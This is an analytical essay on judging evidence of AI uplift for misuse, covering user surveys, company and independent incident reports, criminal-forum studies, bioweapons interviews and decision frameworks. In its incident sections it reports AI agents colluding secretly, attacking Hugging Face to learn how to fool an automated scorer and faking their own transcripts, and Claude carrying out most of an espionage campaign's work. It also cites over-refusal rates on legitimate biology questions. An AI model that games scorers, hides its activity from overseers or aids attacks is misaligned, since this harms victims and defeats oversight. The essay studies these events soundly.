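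Users are more reliable about what they did and what got in their way, because they observed these things directly. Developers in METR's study said that AI tools often lacked unwritten knowledge about a project, such as why a strange-looking line of code had to stay. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Cursor's data supported their accounts, showing that the developers rejected most of its suggestions. Interviews can therefore help explain a result, though Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they often asked about specific hypotheses, which may have influenced the answers.

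Questionnaires can also uncover rule-breaking, as Active Site's exit survey did, but they may miss people who don't want to confess. METR could also look for cheating in screen recordings, and it found cheating in 3 of the 54 it checked.

Survey questions should allow for every possible effect. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, warns that positively framed questions can hide harm. If a survey asks people whether they agree that "AI made me faster", people who were slowed down by AI and people who noticed no effect may both disagree. A better question offers "slower", "no difference" and "faster" as equal choices.

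It also helps to ask about specific events soon after they happen, and to choose questions that researchers can check against a record. A team running a laboratory trial could make changes like these:

| Vague question | Better question | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| How much time did AI save you? | How long did you spend on this step today? | Screen recordings, compared between the arms |
| How much did you use AI? | Which steps did you use AI for today? | Chat logs |
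| Were the AI system's answers accurate? | Which of its instructions did you follow, and what happened? | Chat logs and lab notebooks |
| Did you follow the rules? | Did you use a forbidden tool at any time, even once? | Device and network logs |

Asking for the same estimate in two ways can expose careless or confused answers. METR did this and removed 10 of its 359 original respondents because their answers had too many problems, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and extra questions make a survey longer. Many of METR's respondents complained that its survey was tiring.

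METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. It considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously and partly because employers receive much of the benefit. It suggests repeating the question and actually taking away some respondents' access for a month. This would give people a reason to answer carefully, but their answers would still reflect how much they value AI for comfort as well as productivity.

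In a controlled trial, researchers can measure how wrong users' estimates of uplift are on average. They could ask everyone in the AI arm how likely they would have been to succeed with only the web, and compare the average answer with the success rate in the internet-only arm. Suppose the average answer is 10%, but 30% of the internet-only arm succeed. Random assignment makes the two arms alike apart from chance, so the AI arm has underestimated its success rate without AI, Y(0), and overestimated its uplift, by about 20 percentage points. Researchers could allow for this error when similar users outside a trial describe how much AI helped them, though they still wouldn't know which individuals were wrong.

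## What do accounts and records of real misuse show?

Because offenders don't volunteer for controlled trials, evidence about their use of AI comes from the traces they leave and from accounts by offenders, victims and AI companies. The table ranks these sources by how well they are supported, from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What stands behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs or forensic evidence that an outsider has read | Records from the time, and a reader who does not own them | The owner may choose what the outsider sees |
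| Court records | Evidence that the other side could challenge | The court decides whether the defendant did it, not whether AI made a difference |
| A company's account of its own logs | Records that only the company has read | The company chooses what to disclose |
| Interviews with offenders | Memory of work the speaker did | The speaker may boast, or play down their own part |
| Forum posts | Often nothing but the post | The writer may be selling, showing off or working undercover |
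| Polls of victims or security staff | Impressions of people who were attacked | They rarely see how the attacker worked |

The ranking is rough, because an honest company with complete logs may get closer to the truth than an outsider who sees a tenth of them. Polls come last because respondents usually don't know the fact in question. For example, someone fooled by a fluent fraudulent email doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote it.

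### A company's account of its own logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

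The claim that drew the most attention was that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic inferred this from the pace and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

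Requests at that pace are good evidence that a program, not a person, was sending them. They are weaker evidence that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, because Anthropic does not explain how it measured "work". Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators spent weeks building their software or reading stolen documents without Claude, that time is missing from the total, and Claude's true share was lower.

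Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts among outside researchers. SC Media noted that a handful of successes in 30 attempts is a success rate of roughly 10% to 17%, which could reflect good defences or the limits of the method. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the group to China, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the link. Anthropic's report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their logs.

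Anthropic's report says the company notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders have been able to compare its account with their own records. The public still has to rely on the company's account. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks, now has an entry on the campaign that describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it adds little independent support.

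The 80-90% figure that Anthropic reported for a cyber espionage campaign is Claude's estimated share of the work. It doesn't measure how often Claude succeeded or obeyed. A sceptic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* misread the figure, asking why models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get stonewalling.

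Anthropic had mixed interests in writing this report. It had to admit that spies had misused its product, and it volunteered that Claude often overstated its findings, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. These admissions make the account more believable. But a story about a powerful model can also help sell it, and Anthropic ends by arguing that defenders need the same abilities. Cybercrime researchers differ on the report. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) calls it a thorough analysis, while *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) cites a rebuttal that suggests such operations often fail.

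Even if every figure in the report is right, we cannot work out the uplift from them, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude. The share of work that an AI system does measures labour saved. If the same operators could have handled only three targets by hand, Claude let them attack ten times as many, but Anthropic does not say how many they could have handled. Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks like this one. That may be true, and RAND's tests of Claude Code also suggest it, but it is a forecast, since GTG-1002 was not such a group.

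### When outsiders read the records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and invited in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

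The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but the records showed that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their reasoning and messages suggest that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the benchmark's answers seems a less likely motive, because many of the agents were already confident that their own tasks were impossible.

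METR could check whether the account was complete, which readers could not have done if OpenAI had announced all this itself. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It could also compare accounts from the two sides. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July, Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts matched both accounts. Nobody has published a similar comparison for GTG-1002.

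The outsiders' persistence also mattered. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Nobody could use that set to work out what share of the agents took part, because most of those that stayed out of the attack would be missing. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report as a result. The team didn't learn until its third visit that a word it had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name.

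A log is more reliable than a memory only if the person or program it describes could not edit it. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The fakes it found were all small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigation was also less independent than it might have been. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed to the list of questions, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that nothing OpenAI removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team could not run the main model involved. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, do much of the reading. METR admits that Sol made errors and that it could not rule out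 deliberate deception. It also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR has also asked for more than it got, and The Decoder reports that it wants independent researchers to lead or review such inquiries and be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

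These restrictions are a reason to be cautious about what the report leaves out, but they cast much less doubt on what it includes, because three outsiders saw the underlying records and stand by their conclusions.

The incident is evidence of capability rather than uplift, because the agents were not helping a person to do anything. Unlike the simulated networks described earlier, which had no defenders, Hugging Face was a real company that eventually shut the agents out. But hundreds of agents worked together for days without safety classifiers, and a novice with a subscription would have neither advantage.

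### What offenders say

Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. They coded about 3,200 of the threads by hand, and one of the researchers read thousands more.

They found little sign of uplift for beginners. Sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards, and many people asked for free access. But hardly anyone described successfully using these tools to learn or to write working software, and many complained that the code was unusable without expert help. Beginners seemed to get more from ready-made scripts. AI was more useful to people who could already program, and in businesses that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media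 accounts.

In the same study, Hughes and colleagues had a language model sort all the threads, and it labelled 106 as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, the category closest to testimony of uplift. When the researchers read the threads, they found that almost all of them were in the wrong category, so they did not analyse those counts.

Dupont and colleagues studied a smaller set of 163 threads from January to July 2025, which they chose from 12,707 search results. Their paper is useful for its account of why people on these forums might not tell the truth:

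- Sellers exaggerate. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice, and some products vanished within months. When one user asked where to download "darkGPT", another replied that it sounded like marketing "to attract newbies".
- Skilled offenders keep quiet. A method that works is worth more if competitors and the police don't know about it, so the most valuable uses may never appear.
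- Some of the posters are not offenders at all. Police and security companies place analysts on these forums, and the analysts have to post regularly to keep their cover.

Boasting and sales pitches make AI look more useful than it is, while concealment makes it look less useful, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. The lack of success stories is still informative about beginners, who have less to hide and ask for help in public, but it is much less informative about experts. This evidence is also becoming outdated because the posts all predate the models of 2026.

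Interviews can reach people who don't post online. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance scams, in which criminals build a relationship with someone to take their money. The researchers found that scam organisations already use language models widely, and estimated that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that would be easy to automate.

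This does not contradict the forum research, because Hughes and colleagues also noticed AI in some romance scams and deliberately excluded organised crime groups and states from their study. An insider is a reasonably good source on how a scam divides up its work, because he did that work every day, though he may understate his own part. He is a less reliable source on how much more money the chatbot brought in, for the same reasons that software developers misjudged their own speed. Gressel and colleagues therefore also ran a blinded comparison of AI agents with human operators over long conversations, which interviews cannot provide.

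### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. They wrote that AI "drives 80%" of ransomware attacks, in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025).

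Their own table shows how they got the figure. They listed eight criminal groups that they considered "AI-enabled" and added up the attacks by each one:

| Group | Attacks | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
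| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's article |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's article |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's article on the group's alleged use of AI |
| Total | 2,272 | |

Listed groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in the data, or 80.83%, which is exactly the figure in the paper. Siegel and colleagues had therefore counted every attack by a listed group as "AI-driven", whether or not anyone had found that AI was used in it. By the same method, all of a gang's attacks would count as "AI-driven" if one member had ever used a chatbot to translate an email.

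The labels were doubtful too. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the government advisories mentions AI. The four groups whose labels depend on those advisories account for 1,707 attacks, or three quarters of those attributed to AI-using groups. Without these four groups, the figure would fall from 80% to 20%, and even that would count every attack by the other four groups as AI-powered.

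The claim also grew stronger as people repeated it. In the body of their paper, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", a statement about the attackers, but in their summary they wrote that AI drove the attacks. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in a trade publication article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that this claim rested on "comprehensive, real-world data".

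TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after criticism from security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

Beaumont argued instead that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that companies that respond to attacks find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is better evidence than the paper's because it comes from investigations of individual attacks. But it only shows how the attackers got in, and they could still have used a chatbot to sort the stolen passwords or write the ransom note. The withdrawal leaves the true share of AI-assisted attacks unknown, though nothing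 in the paper suggests that it was close to 80%.

### Former weapons makers and the tacit-knowledge barrier

For biological weapons there are no forums to search and very few attackers to interview, so researchers turned to people who had worked on past state programmes. These programmes were secret and nobody could repeat one as an experiment, which made the memories of former staff the main evidence about what the work demanded. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the best-known study of this kind, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. She argued that written instructions and good equipment were not enough, because much of the necessary skill passed between people who worked side by side. Other researchers interviewed jailed members of Aum Shinrikyo, which had tried and failed to make biological weapons.

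The interviews offer firsthand accounts of the work that no other source could provide. But the interviewees were recalling events from years before, and scientists have some reason to say that their own jobs took rare skill. State programmes also aimed to produce weapons in quantity, which may be harder than anything a small group would attempt. Most importantly, the interviews are evidence only about Y(0), how people fare without AI. They can't show whether a model that answers questions at every step could replace some of what a mentor provides.

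David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit that studies large-scale risks, told Transformer that the Aum cult had not worked out where or how to release the sarin in its botched attack. That was a failure of planning, so the attack is not a good example of missing laboratory skill. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that the planning side of weapons development is less well understood than the laboratory side.

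In October 2026, SecureBio scientists challenged the whole idea that inexperience protects us. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
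|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement, the last item in the table, is a real barrier for novices. On the other items, they point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students enter an engineering biology competition each year, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

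These figures show that many people can learn the basics, but most of those people had teachers, and the figures leave out everyone who tried and gave up. The time estimates come from the authors' roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so they are expert testimony, like the interviews they are meant to answer. The virologists who forecast Active Site's trial greatly overestimated how well beginners would do. The trial supports Jia and colleagues on cell culture, which many novices learned without AI, but much less on DNA assembly.

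So the two sides disagree less than the title suggests. The former weapons scientists were mostly describing the lower rows of the table, while Jia and colleagues think an attacker could succeed with only the upper rows. Whether that is true depends on what the simplest dangerous route requires, which nobody can responsibly publish.

If basic skills are enough and people can learn them in weeks, more people could succeed without AI. The danger would then be greater, but a chatbot would add less to people's bench skills. If people fail for lack of judgement instead, a model that troubleshoots well could make much more difference. Jia and colleagues' argument is therefore a better reason to worry about biological attacks in general than to blame AI for them.

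### Why few attacks is weak evidence

Manheim says attacks are rare, even if the skills are easy to learn, because most people don't want to commit terrorism and those who do rarely have the expertise. With so few attempts, a large change in the chance of success could go unnoticed for years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that nobody succeeds in three years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If AI tripled each person's chance to 3%, the chance that nobody succeeds would fall to 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Three years without a success are therefore less than twice as likely if AI doesn't help as if it triples each person's chance. An analyst who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after three such years, still give the tripling a probability of about 35%.

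Data on real misuse would be even less informative. Capable models are recent, an attack may take years to prepare, and the public may never hear about a plot that failed in someone's garage or a programme that a state kept secret.

Computer crime is different because attacks are common. If chatbots had turned large numbers of beginners into competent hackers by 2025, researchers would probably have seen some trace of it on the forums, so the lack of any trace is some evidence that this didn't happen. Attack counts are less helpful. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after the release of ChatGPT than before. Many other things changed over the same period, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from AI's.

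### Why using a chatbot does not show that it mattered

When police find a chatbot conversation on an attacker's computer, that alone does not show that AI made the attack possible. If 60% of people like the attacker use chatbots, then about 60% of such attackers will have used one even if it helped none of them. The ransomware paper had even less basis for attributing attacks to AI, because it did not establish that the attackers had used AI in the attacks it counted.

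Investigators can learn more from what the attacker did before and after the conversation. If he had been stuck on one step for a month and got past it an hour after asking a chatbot, the help probably mattered, especially if his search history shows that he had looked for the answer elsewhere without finding it. The help probably didn't matter if he had already bookmarked a page with the same instructions. Someone who repeats a chatbot's unusual error almost certainly followed its advice, although the advice may have set him back.

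None of this shows whether he would have found another way by the following week. To estimate that, researchers could design a harmless equivalent of the step he was stuck on and see how many people with similar skills get past it using only the web.

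## How should conflicting evidence be combined into a judgement?

Suppose most users of a new AI system say that it helped them, but a controlled trial shows no significant effect. An analyst can use Bayes' rule, which an earlier section applied to benchmark scores, to weigh both results instead of dismissing one. She asks how much more likely each result would be if the system helps than if it does not.

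### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst is considering the claim that access to an AI system doubles novices' odds of completing a hazardous task. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only alternative is that access makes no difference. She starts by giving the claim a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and updates it like this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

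The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Say she sees a survey in which most users report that the system helped. She would expect this result 90% of the time if the claim is true, but 70% of the time even if the system is useless, because users often credit AI with help it did not give. The likelihood ratio is only 90 ÷ 70, or 1.29, and her estimate rises to 36%.

Suppose instead that she sees a null result, meaning the trial found no significant effect. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a trial of a useless system gives a null result 95% of the time. If the trial has 36% power, as Active Site's laboratory trial had for an effect of this size, it also gives a null result 64% of the time when the claim is true, so her estimate falls to 22%. With 90% power, it would give a null result only 10% of the time when the claim is true, and her estimate would fall to 4%.

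| Evidence | Chance if AI doubles the odds | Chance if AI has no effect | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable survey | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 36% |
| Null trial, 36% power | 64% | 95% | 0.67 | 22% |
| Both of the above | 58% | 67% | 0.87 | 27% |
| Null trial, 90% power | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 4% |
| Significant benefit, 36% power | 36% | 5% | 7.2 | 76% |

The analyst would often see both the survey result and the weak trial's result whether or not the claim is true, even though the two seem to contradict each other. Each therefore moves her estimate only a little, and together they barely move it. The trial would have been much more informative if it had found a benefit, although small trials that reach significance tend to exaggerate the size of an effect.

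Strong evidence also brings analysts' estimates closer together. Two analysts who start at 10% and 60% would end at 7% and 50% after the weak null trial, but at 1% and 14% after the strong one.

Reporting a result only as "not significant" leaves out useful information. In Active Site's trial, nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI arm. Given nine successes, that split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. An analyst who used these counts rather than just the label would go from 30% to about 15%, instead of 22%.

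She may also be asking about a newer model than the one in the trial. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the old result applies to the newer model, and that otherwise it is irrelevant, even the strong null trial lowers her estimate only to 17%.

### Ten experts, one benchmark

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose ten experts say the system helps, and each opinion has the same likelihood ratio as the survey. If their errors are independent, her estimate rises from 30% to 84%. But if all ten drew their conclusion from the same benchmark report, the other nine opinions add nothing to the first, and her estimate should rise only to 36%. Most panels fall between these two cases.

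Experiments can also depend on one another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested six combinations of an AI model and an added safety filter to see whether they blocked risky biology questions more often than harmless ones. Two combinations passed, but they count as one finding because both used the same Claude model and passed because of that model's own refusals. The added filters changed the result by −4.3 and 0.0 percentage points.

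Several well-known studies of biological risk also involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists four early red-team studies and shows that Gryphon took part in three of them, those by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in April 2024, later graded the plans in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. The overlap does not make any of the results wrong, but if the contractor's methods had a flaw, several studies could share it, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears.

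Benchmarks also overlap. METR notes in its essay on the Active Site trial that many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated, even across different fields. Ten passed biology tests are therefore not ten independent signs that a model is dangerous. An eleventh test would usually add less than a small study that uses a different method, such as counting by machine the living cells that novices produce.

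### Two burdens of proof

An analyst who sees a 22% chance that the system doubles the odds cannot say that it is dangerous, since she thinks it probably is not. She also cannot say that it is safe enough unless that chance is acceptable. When the evidence establishes neither claim, the decision depends on which one has to be proved.

Whether to keep stronger safeguards should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, and going without them causes a loss of 10 units if the claim is true and none if it is false. The expected loss without them is 10 times the probability that the claim is true, so they are worth having whenever that probability is above 10%. She should keep them after the weak null trial, which leaves her at 22%, and could drop them after the strong one, which leaves her at 4%.

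Showing that a model is safe also takes a different kind of test from showing that it is dangerous. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US standards agency, advises red teams to use proxy tasks that are at least as easy as causing the real harm. If people fail an easier task, they would probably fail the real one, so their failure supports a claim of safety. Their success would be weaker evidence of danger, because they might still fail the real task. A critic who wants to show that a model is dangerous therefore needs a harder proxy.

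### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have applied safeguards without first showing uplift, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The plan-writing trial described earlier was too weak to show that the model was dangerous, but its result was too close to the company's limit to establish that the model was safe enough. Anthropic added protections because it put the burden of proof on showing safety.

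OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but its evidence was less direct because its biological tests involved only the model. Astra passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, one of them only if refusals count as successes. Counting refusals this way makes sense when a company is checking whether it can still call the model safe, though it would be a poor way to show that Astra is dangerous.

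OpenAI concluded that Astra's low scores on harder tests ruled out the more serious risk of helping experts create new threats. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but found it a much closer call. A company that strengthens safeguards whenever it cannot clearly rule out a danger should explain why it considers the danger clearly ruled out in such a close case.

The "cannot rule out" rule would require a developer to treat every later model as dangerous once new models pass most of the developer's tests, as has happened in biology according to METR's essay. The rule still leads to cautious decisions, but it stops distinguishing one model from another. A developer can limit this problem by stating in advance what result would justify relaxing the safeguards.

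### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Amazon researchers and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a more explicit rule, the threshold exceedance framework. Gupta and colleagues used it to judge the 527-person planning exercise described earlier. It works in five steps:

1. Choose participants who know enough to follow a model's advice but are not specialists.
2. Define the attack, including the stages that a plan must cover and the scale of harm, here at least 100 casualties in most scenarios.
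3. Compare plans made with the model and with the web alone, using the rule for "material" uplift described earlier. The same measure must improve in both new and revised plans.
4. Apply three further criteria to the plans written with the model. Specialists must rate at least 10% of them as containing expert-level instruction, more than 70% must involve scientific instructions from the model, and the estimated chance of success must exceed a threshold based on past attacks.
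5. Declare uplift only if the model meets all these criteria at once.

| Field | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Scientific instructions | Chance of delivering the weapon (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96.0% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96.0% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
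| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97.0% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

(For the nuclear scenario, "delivering" means obtaining and smuggling the material.)

Only the radiological plans met every criterion. The rule is explicit enough for outsiders to change one part and see whether the verdict changes. For biology, part of the verdict does change. Technical specialists gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties on average, and operational specialists gave them 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, but the average of the two, about 11%, would be well above it.

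Gupta and colleagues asked both panels about the plan as a whole, so the panels gave two estimates of the same quantity, and these differ by more than a factor of seven. A cautious analyst would not automatically choose the lower, more reassuring estimate. Using the lower figure would be sensible if each panel had judged a different part of the attack, since a plan is only as good as its weakest part.

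The threshold is debatable too. In the historical database, none of 89 biological plots caused 100 casualties. Four caused at least 10, and Gupta and colleagues treated 4% as a reasonable upper bound on the rate of mass-casualty attacks. A 2% threshold would fit a record of no such attacks at least as well, and the biological plans would have exceeded it even with the lower estimate. Neither change would have produced a finding of biological uplift under the framework, because the plans also fell short on weapon delivery and showed no material uplift.

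Two of the further criteria hardly distinguish between fields, since the model met them in all four. The test for scientific instructions checks for words such as "steps" or "procedure" together with words such as "gram" or "liter", so a bread recipe could pass it.

Requiring improvement in both kinds of plan also makes uplift harder to establish. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not of new ones, and an attacker could use the model just to revise an existing plan. However, the extra day of work may explain the improvement. A control group that revised without the model would have settled this more directly.

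The framework's first step excludes experts. Gupta and colleagues argue that including them would inflate the measured uplift because experts can already do the task, but random assignment should prevent that by putting experts in both groups. A better reason to exclude them is that most company thresholds are about novices. However, the framework then cannot rule out that a model helps experts.

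The paper also sets a lower bar for acting than for declaring uplift. It recommends fixing and retesting a model before broad release if the model shows material uplift or exceeds any of the further thresholds. Read literally, this recommendation covers all four fields, but the fixes that Gupta and colleagues describe focused on the areas where uplift met or came close to the threshold, mainly radiological attacks.

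On balance, the framework is better for making a decision open to challenge than for testing safety. Several of its choices put the burden of proof on those who claim the model is dangerous, so a developer that wants to show its model is safe enough would need to reverse some of them.

### What official texts accept

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also comply by other means. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

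The Code separates measurements from testimony. It lists "human uplift studies" as an example of model evaluation, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming. It puts interviews with experts, expert panels and surveys of lay people under "model-independent information", together with literature reviews and records of past incidents. Developers use the model-independent information to design their evaluations and estimate the risk.

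The Code requires evaluations in the full assessment before release to be valid and reproducible. It sets no such standard for interviews and surveys, but it does not allow them to replace evaluations. It also does not require an uplift study, because its lists are only examples. It suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Active Site's laboratory sessions ran for about twice that long, so a similar trial would not fit into the minimum.

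The developer bears the burden of proof and may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and the past inaccuracy of similar assessments. It must also report any foreseeable conditions that would undermine its conclusion. For risks where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, the Code endorses the precautionary principle.

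If a model scores no higher on a benchmark than an earlier one that the developer has already found acceptable, and there is no other reason to expect more risk, the developer does not need an outside evaluation. This is because, as described earlier, a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, published in January 2025, follows similar reasoning. It suggests starting with automated tests that take few resources and might show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then running more intensive tests if the results are unclear or worrying. The draft says uplift studies "generally provide more reliable evidence" about real-world capabilities than having experts question a model. It still recommends structured ways of consulting experts, such as Delphi, to estimate risk, and asks developers to note where the experts disagree.

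NIST suggests that developers compare their past predictions with what happened after similar models came out. This would help outsiders judge how much to trust a company's next assessment, much as test questions help show how much weight to give each expert.

### How early to act

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, argues that the evidence did not support the attention and resources going into biological risk. The studies that compared chatbots with the internet had found no clear uplift. Even if a chatbot provided better information, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and nobody had measured how much such information raised the chance of a completed attack. The paper recommends studying the whole chain from information to attack and paying more attention to specialised biological tools.

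The argument about the whole chain has held up well, since Active Site's trial later found that better access to information did not clearly lead to more finished laboratory work. The claim that chatbots add little beyond what the internet provides has held up less well, because newer models greatly improved novices' answers and plans. Even in 2024 that claim was stronger than the evidence supported, since the early studies were small and a null result from a small study should lower an estimate of uplift only a little.

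People who agree that the evidence is thin can still support different policies. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called the risks "still largely speculative", but urged developers and policymakers to consider guardrails in advance because AI might improve quickly and unpredictably. Such disagreements are partly about the consequences of being wrong. Two people can both give a danger a 22% probability and still disagree about safeguards, if one thinks they are justified above 10% and the other only above 40%.

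The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to measure than the danger they are meant to reduce. On a set of legitimate biology questions, Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while two models from other companies refused none. The questions came from a benchmark designed to find unnecessary refusals, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But refusals like these could slow useful research, including work on vaccines, and a judgement about safeguards should take that into account.

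One reason for governments not to wait for a statistically significant trial result before acting is that trials can miss a real danger. If two trials each had a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds, both would miss it 41% of the time, and a government that required a significant result would not act.

METR's essay separates the decision to develop safeguards from the decision to switch them on. Recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial finds uplift may have to delay a release or go without protection. Switching a filter on inconveniences legitimate users, which building it does not, so a company can reasonably start building at a lower probability of danger than it would require before switching the filter on. Early use can also help the company find and correct unnecessary refusals.

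The essay's proposed twice-yearly trials could change how developers interpret their benchmarks. If a model scores higher than an earlier one but helps novices no more, developers would know to give that benchmark less weight. If a trial finds more uplift than the scores suggested, they could tighten their safeguards. The essay accepts that the risk may be higher for a few months between trials, provided that misuse is unlikely and the developer can still change the safeguards.

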